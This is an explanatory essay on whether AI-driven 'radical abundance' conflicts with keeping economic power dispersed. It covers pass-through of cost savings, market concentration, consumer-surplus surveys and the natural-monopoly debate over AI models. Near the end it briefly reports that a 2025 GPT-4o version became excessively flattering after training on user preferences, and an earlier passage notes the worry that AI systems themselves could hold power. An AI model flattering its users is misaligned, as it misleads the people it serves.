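# Radical abundance from AI and the cost of keeping economic power dispersed

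## What is radical abundance, and why might it conflict with keeping economic power dispersed?

Radical abundance is a state in which advanced technology makes most goods and services cheap enough for nearly everyone to have plenty of them. The phrase comes from writing on nanotechnology. The heads of the leading AI companies now use it, or similar terms, to describe the world they hope to build, where medical care, energy and expert advice cost very little.

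A small number of firms make the chips, run the data centres and train the models that could bring about this abundance. The technology that lowers prices could also give those firms, or their owners, a large share of a country's income and a lot of influence over its government. Rules might prevent that, but they also have drawbacks, which may include reducing the abundance.

### From nanotechnology to AI

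The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2013) named the idea in *Radical Abundance*. He argued that atomically precise manufacturing would let people make far more of what they want at a lower cost, with solar arrays costing no more than cardboard and foil. Atomically precise manufacturing is a narrower term than "nanotechnology". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy excludes carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, for example, because they do not let anyone manufacture large structures by following a program. If a machine could do this, the price of a product would cover little besides materials, energy, the design and the use of the machine. The design and the machine would have owners, so the question of who collects the payment would remain.

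Drexler thought abundance would reduce conflict over wealth. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that if humanity had a thousand times its present resources, cooperation would become the safer way to end up better off. Someone who can count on 500 times their present wealth has little reason to risk it in a fight for 1,000 times. Drexler has since given AI the central role, writing in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary".

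Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects labour and intelligence to become cheap. According to GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" described AI pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and proposed taxes on companies and land in response. A labour price near zero would benefit those who buy labour, but it would also mean wages near zero for the workers who supply it.

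In a 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling of computing power every 18 months, amounts to only about 1.6 times a year. In June 2025 Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argued that as machines take over the building of data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about one two-hundredth of a cent at 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Altman's forecast is about cost, but the price users pay also depends on how much competition the seller faces.

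Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, begins his case for radical abundance with energy (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). If AI helps to solve fusion, better batteries and superconductors, he argues, energy would cost almost nothing, and desalination plants, which need only power and sea water, could end water shortages. Splitting sea water would also yield hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, and cheap rocket fuel would help to open the asteroids to mining, though he allowed decades for building the infrastructure. Perrigo replied that somebody would still amass wealth by mining the asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power, which "has to be addressed politically". A year later he was still describing "radical abundance", but he emphasised personalised medicine and new materials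 within 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies more on medicine and ordinary markets. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He expected markets to bring down the cost of other valuable technologies, as they did with mobile phones. He thought AI would eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would stop making sense, because most people might have nothing left to sell. He treated unequal wealth as a separate problem from unequal access to technology, and a harder one.

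The venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues that talk of AI abundance confuses what a technology could do with what people will actually get. He also objects that it treats AI as a deus ex machina, without saying who will hold power, which could include the AI systems themselves. The criticism fits Hassabis's reasoning well, since every step is about physics rather than ownership. It is less fair to Altman, who wants superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", although *The Gentle Singularity* gives no mechanism for achieving that. It is least fair to Amodei, who has since written at length about concentrated wealth.

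### Who gets the gain when a cost falls

Suppose a shop would pay up to $100 to have a contract checked. The work costs a law firm $60, and AI cuts that to $10. For simplicity, assume the seller has no other costs.

| | Cost | Price | Consumer surplus | Seller's excess profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| With AI and strong competition | $10 | $10 | $90 | $0 |
| With AI and one dominant seller | $10 | $50 | $50 | $40 |

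Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. AI saves $50 in either case. Under competition, the shop gets all of it. The dominant seller lowers the price by only $10, so the pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches the buyer, is 20%. The other $40 is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, because the seller would still do the work for $10. The table omits a further loss. A poorer shop that would pay at most $30 would buy at $10 but not at $50, so at the higher price its $20 of surplus is lost.

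The markup is the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, here 5. A high markup does not prove that a firm earns rent. An AI developer may spend billions of dollars training a model before it sells anything, and then serve each customer for a fraction of a cent. Charging close to that fraction would bankrupt it. Rent is only the income left after the developer has recovered its investment plus the return needed to attract that investment.

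Competition also does not determine how income is divided between workers and owners. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that pays for work, so if the labour share is 60%, the capital share is 40%. In the competitive row of the table, the shop keeps the whole saving, but the $60 that mostly paid lawyers has become $10 that mostly pays for chips, buildings and electricity. The capital share can therefore rise while prices fall and no one earns a rent. Someone who has lost a salary and owns no assets may be unable to afford even the cheap version.

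### Four things that "concentration" can mean

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Economists often measure it by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A market of four firms with 25% each scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score rises to 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to the large firm. A pure monopoly scores 100² = 10,000.

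*Market power* is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers to rivals. It often accompanies concentration, but not always. A firm with 70% of sales may have to price close to cost if its market is contestable, meaning that new firms could easily enter and undercut it. Conversely, a market with dozens of small software suppliers can have a low HHI and high markups if customers would find it hard to move their data to another supplier.

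*Concentrated ownership of wealth* means that a few people own much of the wealth, whether or not firms compete. Every citizen could own an equal share of a monopoly through a public fund, and one family could own every firm in a fiercely competitive industry. Concentration is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compared the fortune of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, about 2% of US GDP, with Elon Musk's, roughly $700 billion. The same 2% today would be about $600 billion. Measuring fortunes against GDP helps compare eras, but GDP is a year's output rather than a stock of wealth, so the figure does not mean that either man owned 2% of the economy. Amodei also imagined chip, AI and application companies with combined revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a value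 of about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions.

*Political power* is influence over what governments do. Money can buy some of it, through lobbying for example. Amodei makes a more basic argument, that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without the population. If AI does the work, ordinary people lose that leverage, even if they are materially well off. The bloggers Rudolf and Florence, in an otherwise hopeful essay on life after scarcity, argue that industrialisation happened to tie national power to a large, educated and prosperous middle class, and that nobody knows whether an AI economy will do the same.

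Economic power, as a general term, means control over resources, through market power or ownership, that lets its holder shape what others can do.

### Where abundance and dispersal pull apart

AI reaches its users through a chain of industries. Chip companies design and make the processors. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers rent it to train AI models, the most capable of which at any given time are called frontier models. Application companies build products on top, such as a coding tool or a medical assistant. Some firms work at several levels. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, and Perrigo counts it among the few companies with enough infrastructure to pursue human-level AI. A rent can arise at any level. If a thousand application companies compete hard but all depend on one chip supplier,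 that supplier may keep most of the gain. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reduce model developers' market power but don't lower the price of chips.

The conflict comes largely from economies of scale. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, that running it costs almost nothing, and that 100 million people want it. One developer can cover its costs by charging each person $10. Four developers, each training its own model and serving a quarter of the users, would have to charge $40. In this invented example, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could, and a rule that splits the market among four firms wastes $3 billion on duplicated training. But a monopolist can charge more than $10. If it charges $60, users are better off with four competing firms charging $40. Competitors may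 also find cheaper ways to train models. Whether dispersal reduces or increases abundance is an empirical question that depends on which of these effects is larger.

Governments can use two kinds of rules to keep economic power dispersed. Competition rules act on markets by blocking mergers, breaking up firms, or requiring a dominant firm to deal with its rivals on fair terms. Tax and ownership rules change who receives the income, through taxes on profits or wealth, or through public funds that hold shares for everyone. Neither kind can replace the other. Breaking a monopoly into four equal firms cuts the HHI from 10,000 to 2,500, but if the old shareholders receive shares in all four, ownership is as concentrated as before. A wealth tax can shrink the largest fortunes without changing any firm's markup. Political power may remain concentrated even if governments use both kinds of rules.

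What a rule takes from society, its regulatory cost, comes in four kinds:

- compliance spending, such as the fees of lawyers and auditors;
- lost output, as when a forced break-up throws away economies of scale;
- delayed innovation, when a useful product waits for approval;
- deterred entry, when a start-up never opens because it could not afford the first two years of paperwork.

Compliance spending shows up in company accounts, but there is almost no record of the firms deterred from entering a market, so that effect is as easy to exaggerate as to ignore. How much either should count is also disputed, since Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI could make growth easy and sharing it the hard part.

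### Three claims

The argument over AI and economic power centers on three claims. They concern different kinds of power, so more than one may be true.

**Some argue that the gains spread by themselves and that rules mostly slow them down.** Their favourite precedent is mobile phones. They also borrow from a separate debate, which began with Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, about the procedures that stop rich countries from building things. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, applies Klein and Thompson's argument to AI. His example of procedure defeating its own purpose is California's high-speed railway, whose cost rose from $33 billion to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews. A railway is a weak guide to software, which needs no right of way, but a better one to data centres and power lines. Frazier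 also wants public computing and public data banks so that small developers can compete, rather than leaving everything to the market.

**Without rules, a few owners take the gains or the power.** In *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* (2026), John Cassidy asked what happens if the benefits stay largely with the corporations and investors that own the technology. According to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, Altman can imagine worlds in which AI "really concentrates power and wealth" and thinks preventing them should be a main goal of policy. Owners could take most of the money, or they could let prices fall, leave everyone comfortable, and still end up deciding what governments do. Evidence of cheap goods would address only the first of these worries.

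**The rules themselves concentrate power.** A large firm can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, and a small one cannot. Frazier says the patchwork of American state laws on AI favours established companies with substantial legal departments for this reason. Others allege intent. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of human extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise sees a bid for authority in the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep people safe from it. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms end up steering the regulator meant to restrain them. Motive is poor evidence either way, because a company can profit from a true warning, and a rule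 can shut out small firms even if nobody designed it to protect large ones.

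## How much of the gain from cheap AI reaches the public without new rules?

The case for leaving markets alone rests on history. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, rivals copy it and the price falls towards the new cost. The firm earns extra profit for a while, but the lasting saving goes to buyers. If AI follows that pattern, most of the gain will reach the public without new rules.

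### What innovators kept in the past

In a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created. Boudreaux (2014), in *Nordhaus on the Sharing of the Benefits of Market-Driven Innovation*, treats the figure as evidence that market economies widely share the benefits of new technology.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, defines "Schumpeterian profits" as those that firms earn when they can capture the returns from innovation. He inferred them from economy-wide data rather than adding up the profits on particular inventions. When productivity rises, costs fall, and profits rise more if innovators keep the savings than if they pass them on through lower prices. From postwar data on US businesses outside farming, he concluded that innovators at first kept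 about 7% of the savings, and that this advantage wore off at about 20% a year.

The 7% becomes 2.2% because the income shrinks each year while the saving stays the same. A permanent saving of $100 a year, discounted at 9%, is worth about $1,111 today. An income that starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, discounted at the same rate, is worth about $24, or 2.2% of $1,111.

The estimate is an average over half a century and a whole economy, and it includes many improvements that anyone could copy. It also depends on separating the profits of innovation from the ordinary return on capital, which is hard to do with national accounts. It may not apply to AI, mainly because rivals may not catch up as quickly. By the same arithmetic, an AI firm that kept half the saving at first, and whose lead wore off at only 2% a year, would keep about 41%. Even a 2.2% share would be $110 billion a year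 if AI were worth $5 trillion a year.

### What has happened to AI prices

The evidence from the AI market covers a short period but is mostly favourable. Providers charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a price index for language models that adjusts for their scores on common benchmarks. According to its *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

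Prices fell by roughly half each year over the 27 months, much more slowly than the tenfold yearly fall that Altman describes, which would have cut them by more than 99%. Part of the gap arises because Altman was describing the cost of a fixed level of capability, and the cheapest model at a given level falls in price much faster than the market as a whole.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price buyers paid was fairly flat during 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Buyers mostly used the gain to get better models rather than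 to reduce their bills.

New developers keep entering this market and the leading model rarely stays on top for more than a few months, so these prices reflect real competition. But some of Demirer and colleagues' findings fit the free-market case less well. Closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, tend to stay at their launch price until a successor replaces them. In a typical week, prices changed on only 0.9% of closed-model usage, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can host and sell.

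Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but in December 2025 they handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Nagle and Yue (2025), also using OpenRouter data, put closed models' average share at 80% and their average price at six times that of open models. They estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the whole market. Its customers are mostly app developers, who can probably switch models more easily than a bank or a hospital can.

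Buyers may choose more expensive closed models because those models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. They may also distrust an unfamiliar brand or worry about privacy and support, which lets a seller keep its price up even if its product is no better. Demirer and colleagues leave both explanations open, but they did find that most firms stick to one model. More than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others still gave one model over 90% of their work. Buyers who rarely switch put less pressure on prices than the number of sellers would suggest.

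### What users say it is worth to them

Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so prices are a poor guide to what the public gains. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use these tools whether they would give up all of them for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average consumer surplus.

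In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. With 115 million adult users, that comes to about $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the same research, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion a year earlier. The rise since March came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly.

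Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of $172 billion in consumer surplus with worldwide consumer spending on these tools of about $14 billion in 2025. On those numbers, users keep more than nine-tenths of the value. Collis and Brynjolfsson found a similar split for 2024, with $97 billion of surplus against roughly $7 billion of US revenue, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

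I would not lean too heavily on the nine-tenths.

The spending figure is based on a mid-2025 forecast by the consultancy Gartner, and it leaves out what businesses pay. Three quarters of the people surveyed had no paid subscription, so someone else has to pay for the chips used to answer their questions. To the extent that investors are doing so, part of the surplus is a subsidy that may not last.

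Users also differ widely in how much they value AI. The median user would have given it up for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion, so most of the estimate comes from a minority of users who value AI highly. The estimate could be too low, since 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation caps values there. The question was also hypothetical, so people may not have answered as they would act.

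### The same technology with and without competition

These surveys describe a market in which several firms still compete for users. To see what could change if one firm won, suppose demand for some service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and AI cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 10. Competing firms charge the unit cost. A monopolist earns the most by charging halfway between the unit cost and 100, the price at which nobody would buy.

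| | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no AI | 60 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| Competition, with AI | 10 | 90 | 4,050 | 0 |
| Monopoly, no AI | 80 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Monopoly, with AI | 55 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 2,025 |

Buyers are better off with a monopolist that has AI (1,012.5) than with competing firms that lack it (800). If a government could prevent the monopoly only by keeping AI out, doing so would make buyers worse off. This is the best argument for tolerating some market power.

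But buyers still miss most of the gain from AI under the monopoly. Compared with competition without AI, their surplus rises by only 212.5, less than 7% of the 3,250 they would gain from competition with AI. The monopolist takes two thirds of the surplus that its market produces. A further 1,012.5 is lost because 45 units that people would have bought at a price of 10 go unsold at 55.

Neither result holds for every market. Buyers are better off with an AI monopolist than with competition and the old technology only if AI cuts the unit cost from 60 to below 20. At a cost of 30, their surplus under monopoly would be 612.5, too little to make up for the loss of competition. A monopolist passes on half of any cost saving with the straight-line demand above, but other demand curves give different results. If a 1% price rise always lost the firm 3% of its sales, it would charge 1.5 times its cost,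 so a fall in cost from 60 to 10 would cut its price from 90 to 15, the same percentage cut as under competition. The example also leaves out the cost of developing the AI.

### When the buyers are also the workers

That example assumes that AI does not affect buyers' incomes. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) drop this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* and reach a less encouraging result. In their model, a country imports AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in one sector can use AI and sell many different products. Firms in the other sector cannot use AI and hire both skilled and unskilled workers.

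A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers. They move to the rest of the economy, where each extra worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall. The AI supplier can charge adopting firms two kinds of fee, both of which leave the country. A usage fee applies to each unit a firm produces, which raises its costs and prices. An access fee is a fixed charge for using AI at all. It means fewer firms can afford to operate, so buyers have less variety.

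This can produce what Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Suppose a displaced worker's pay falls from $100 to $80 a day, while cheap AI lowers prices by 10%. The $80 now buys what about $89 used to buy, so the worker is already worse off. If the AI supplier then raises its fees until prices return to their old level, the $80 buys only what $80 used to buy.

In many standard models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaced, because firms go back to hiring them. In this model, a firm either adopts AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee brings back no jobs. The double harm is not inevitable, but it is more likely when households spend a sizable share of their income on products made with AI, and when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the rest of the economy.

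The supplier's fees are limited because firms can return to human labour, which has become cheaper. Suppose a firm could produce a unit for $60 without AI, and needs $10 of skilled labour per unit with it. If there is no access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $50 per unit. If it adds an access fee equal to the firm's other fixed costs, the firm will accept a usage fee of at most about $32, assuming fixed wages and fairly similar products (an elasticity of substitution of 3). If a regulator capped only the usage fee, at $32, the supplier could still add this access fee. Prices per unit would fall, but fixed costs would double, which would halve the number of firms if national income stayed the same. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that effective regulation has to cover both fees.

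When the supplier charges the most that firms will accept, firms save little by adopting AI and have little reason to cut prices. Money that used to pay domestic workers now goes abroad. This can make the country as a whole poorer, so the conclusion that the public gains even when a monopolist supplies the AI does not hold in this case.

Athey and Scott Morton present the model as a research agenda and do not estimate the size of any of these effects. The worst outcomes require a supplier with few rivals, and the price data so far do not show that. In the United States, much of the profit would also stay in the country, although they think the import assumption is a useful approximation wherever profits do not circulate widely at home. They also accept that limiting the supplier's rents too aggressively could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. In the model, the free-market case holds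 only if AI prices fall along with costs and displaced workers find productive work elsewhere.

### What a socially minded AI firm would charge

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as earn profits. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a firm with such aims would charge if it had a monopoly over an AI that can replace human labour. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

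Lehr and Restrepo start from Lerner's rule, which gives the most profitable price for a monopolist: (P − MC)/P = 1/ε. P is the price, MC is the cost of making one more unit, and ε is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. They replace the 1 on the right with a number M that reflects the firm's aims, and M is 1 if the firm cares only about profit. Caring about the total benefit to society pushes M towards 0, where price equals MC. Caring about workers who might lose income can raise M again, even above 1.

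They then apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do the work in each at half the cost of a person, so work that used to cost $100 costs an AI firm $50. A firm that cares only about profit charges about $66 at first, then raises the price to $75 as people leave the occupation and it faces less competition from human workers. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy charges about $57.50 at first and $60 in the long run. Customers end up with half of the saving from the first firm and 80% from the second.

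Lehr and Restrepo find that concern for the poor gives a firm almost no reason to charge more for AI that replaces low-paid workers, because those workers do not all live in poor households. The average cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. A firm that instead puts a high value on keeping jobs stable would at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially for AI that replaces low-paid work, and would drop the extra charge as workers moved to other occupations.

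Lehr and Restrepo advise socially minded firms with market power to mostly avoid using that power. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers, since a monopolist already restricts its use by charging too much. In their model, the higher price does protect workers, but consumers lose more than that protection is worth. In Athey and Scott Morton's account, by contrast, a small increase in the price of AI saves no jobs.

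The dollar figures depend on assumed values for demand and for the cost of AI, so they are best used to compare types of firm. The model includes no mechanism that would make a firm socially minded. Without new rules, customers would be relying on the company to give up profit voluntarily and on its investors to allow it.

### What cheap AI does not make cheap

Even if every AI company charged no more than its costs, some things would stay expensive, possibly including the use of AI itself. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than simpler systems. The price of a token can therefore fall much faster than the cost of completing a task. If the token price falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The agent may still cost much less than paying a person to spend all day on the same work.

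Land is a harder limit. AI could make it cheaper to design and build a house, but it cannot add plots to the centre of a city. If residents save money on legal advice and software and use it to bid for the same homes, some of that money goes to landowners. Energy is somewhere in between. People can build more power stations, but that takes time and permits, and meanwhile data centres compete with other users for electricity. The OECD notes that control of generation and grid connections could become a source of market power.

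Some work still needs people. When productivity rises in some industries, services whose productivity does not rise become relatively more expensive. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this problem, now called the Baumol effect, in 1966, using the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere.

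Suppose an hour's work produces either one shirt or one hour of care for an elderly person, and each costs $20. New machines then let a worker make ten shirts an hour. If wages stay at $20 an hour, a shirt now costs $2 and an hour of care still costs $20. For a household that buys one of each, care rises from 50% to 91% of the total. Care takes up more of the budget but is as affordable as before, because an hour of it still costs an hour's wages.

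AI may not follow this pattern. The Baumol effect depends on productive industries bidding up wages elsewhere, but Athey and Scott Morton point out that AI often pushes workers out of the industries that adopt it. If many of them look for jobs in care, wages there could fall, and care could become cheaper at the expense of the people who provide it.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a related idea in their "weak links" model of growth. Producing something takes many tasks, and doing one extremely well does not make up for doing another slowly. Formally, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is less than one. The table shows how much total output would rise if that elasticity were one half, AI took over some tasks, and people did the rest at their old pace.

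| Share of tasks done by AI | AI is 10 times as productive | AI is 1,000 times as productive | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

When AI does half the tasks, making it 100 times better adds almost nothing, because people can't do the other half any faster. Extending AI to more tasks matters much more. Moving the people whose tasks AI took over to the remaining tasks also helps. If they could double the pace of that work, the upper limit in the first row would rise from 2 to 4. This kind of limit disappears if AI can eventually do every task, so the model is a better guide to the transition than to a world in which people have nothing left to sell.

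Weak links slow the arrival of abundance, but they can also spread the gains more widely. If AI did half the tasks at ten times the old productivity, about 91% of the income in a competitive market would go to the people doing the other half. If the scarce input were land or electricity instead of labor, that income would go to the owners of the land or electricity.

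## Will the AI industry itself end up in a few hands?

Buyers keep most of the savings from AI only while its suppliers compete. Several lawyers and economists doubt that this competition will last, because the costs of building AI seem to favour one large firm over several smaller ones. The market for models shows little sign of consolidating so far, but the markets for chips and chipmaking equipment are already much more concentrated.

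### The case for a natural monopoly

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies control the technologies that a booming market for AI applications is built on. Korinek and Vipra (2024) saw fierce competition among model developers at the time of writing *Concentrating Intelligence*, but also growing pressure towards natural monopoly.

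Economists write the condition for a natural monopoly in terms of C(Q), the lowest cost at which one firm can supply a quantity Q:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however the total divides into Q1 and Q2. Say it costs $1 billion a year to train an up-to-date model and a fifth of a cent to answer each query.

| Queries a year | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
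| 500 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 5,000 billion | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |

The condition holds in both rows, and would hold in a market of any size, because the second firm always spends another $1 billion on training. But in the larger market, that $1 billion raises the total by a much smaller percentage, and competition could easily be worth the expense.

Training costs have been rising, however. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a single model would cost around $100 billion to train by 2029. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to answer their queries, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion a year, the market has room for six developers. If the $30 billion then doubles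 each year while the $5 billion triples, there is room for four a year later and only two the year after. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether customer revenue net of the cost of answering queries will grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

Size may bring other advantages. Developers can train on their users' conversations, so a popular model may improve faster and attract more users. Other data has become harder to get. In one count, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. The large technology companies, however, own huge stores of search queries, emails and videos. Skilled researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a new firm usually has to pay extra to hire them.

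A cloud company that also sells its own models could charge rival developers more for computing, or give them its worst chips. But such integration can also lower prices. In the earlier example, with demand of P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 10, a monopolist charged 55. If a monopoly chip supplier sold to a separate monopoly developer, each would add its own markup. The supplier would charge the developer 55, and the developer would charge its customers 77.5. If the two merged, the price would fall back to 55. Whether integration helps buyers depends on whether it removes a second markup or cuts off a rival.

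Companies can form such ties without merging. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested almost $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* cites a January 2025 staff report on such deals by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency. These deals tie the most promising model developers to the firms they might otherwise displace.

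### The reply: followers catch up

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer these arguments for the model market, but not for chips or cloud computing.

They begin with the fixed cost, which they think people should compare with the size of the market it opens up. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with about $5 billion to run ChatGPT and more than $13 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, splitting the same customers between two developers would raise total costs by a sixth, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

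But the same figures imply that OpenAI makes a profit of about $7 billion, while Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers are losing a lot of money. They attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. Much of that is a fixed cost too, since a developer has to do its research whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. If the missing $7 billion all went to fixed costs, a second developer would raise total costs by about 60%.

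Goldstein and Salib also point out that high fixed costs alone don't make a natural monopoly. Once a ping-pong ball factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison suits AI models less well, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its existing model onto more chips without training it again.

Their main argument is that building the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but followers can match it cheaply six months later. One reason is that training methods improve. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level halves every eight months. The other reason is that extra computing brings diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in computing cut a model's errors by 10%, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would make only about 11% more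 errors.

Goldstein and Salib's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, a much better model. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure leaves out research as well, and that anyone can now build on what DeepSeek learned.

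That comparison covers about 21 months, from March 2023 to late 2024, rather than six. If costs halve every eight months, matching a $1 billion model costs about $160 million after 21 months but about $600 million after six. V3 was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time, so DeepSeek did far better than this trend would predict. Either its engineers were unusually good, or the cost of a final training run is a poor guide to what it takes to keep up.

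The entry of new developers is better evidence for their view. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from 2 to 8. A small, cheap model can be the best at its price, so this doesn't mean that eight companies can build the most capable model.

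### How much pressure open-weight models exert

Much of the competition from fast followers comes from open-weight models. These models handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025, but usage may have changed a lot since then. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there in July 2026.

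The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and use differs from revenue. If closed models cost six times as much, as they did on average in the earlier OpenRouter data, open models with two thirds of the use would earn only a quarter of the revenue. Even so, a closed developer that raised its prices would risk losing many of these customers.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can replace competition policy. Some of these models are more open than others, and anyone who runs one still needs chips, and often a cloud company. The supply of open models also depends on the plans of the firms that fund them. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and partly because it had started late, and a model below the frontier would have attracted little attention unless it was free. A developer in that position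 might stop giving its models away once it caught up.

### User data and the rewards of leading

Goldstein and Salib think the data advantage has mostly gone, because developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a hard problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good practice problems and hardly at all on how many people use the chatbot. Training too heavily on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

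This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but less so for work that has to be tested in the real world. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI that learns an electrician's job by directing a person over video, although they doubt that the amount of such data would be the limiting factor. Practice problems and the computing to run them are also fixed costs, which larger firms can spread over more customers. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen that advantage of size even as it weakens the advantage of having more data.

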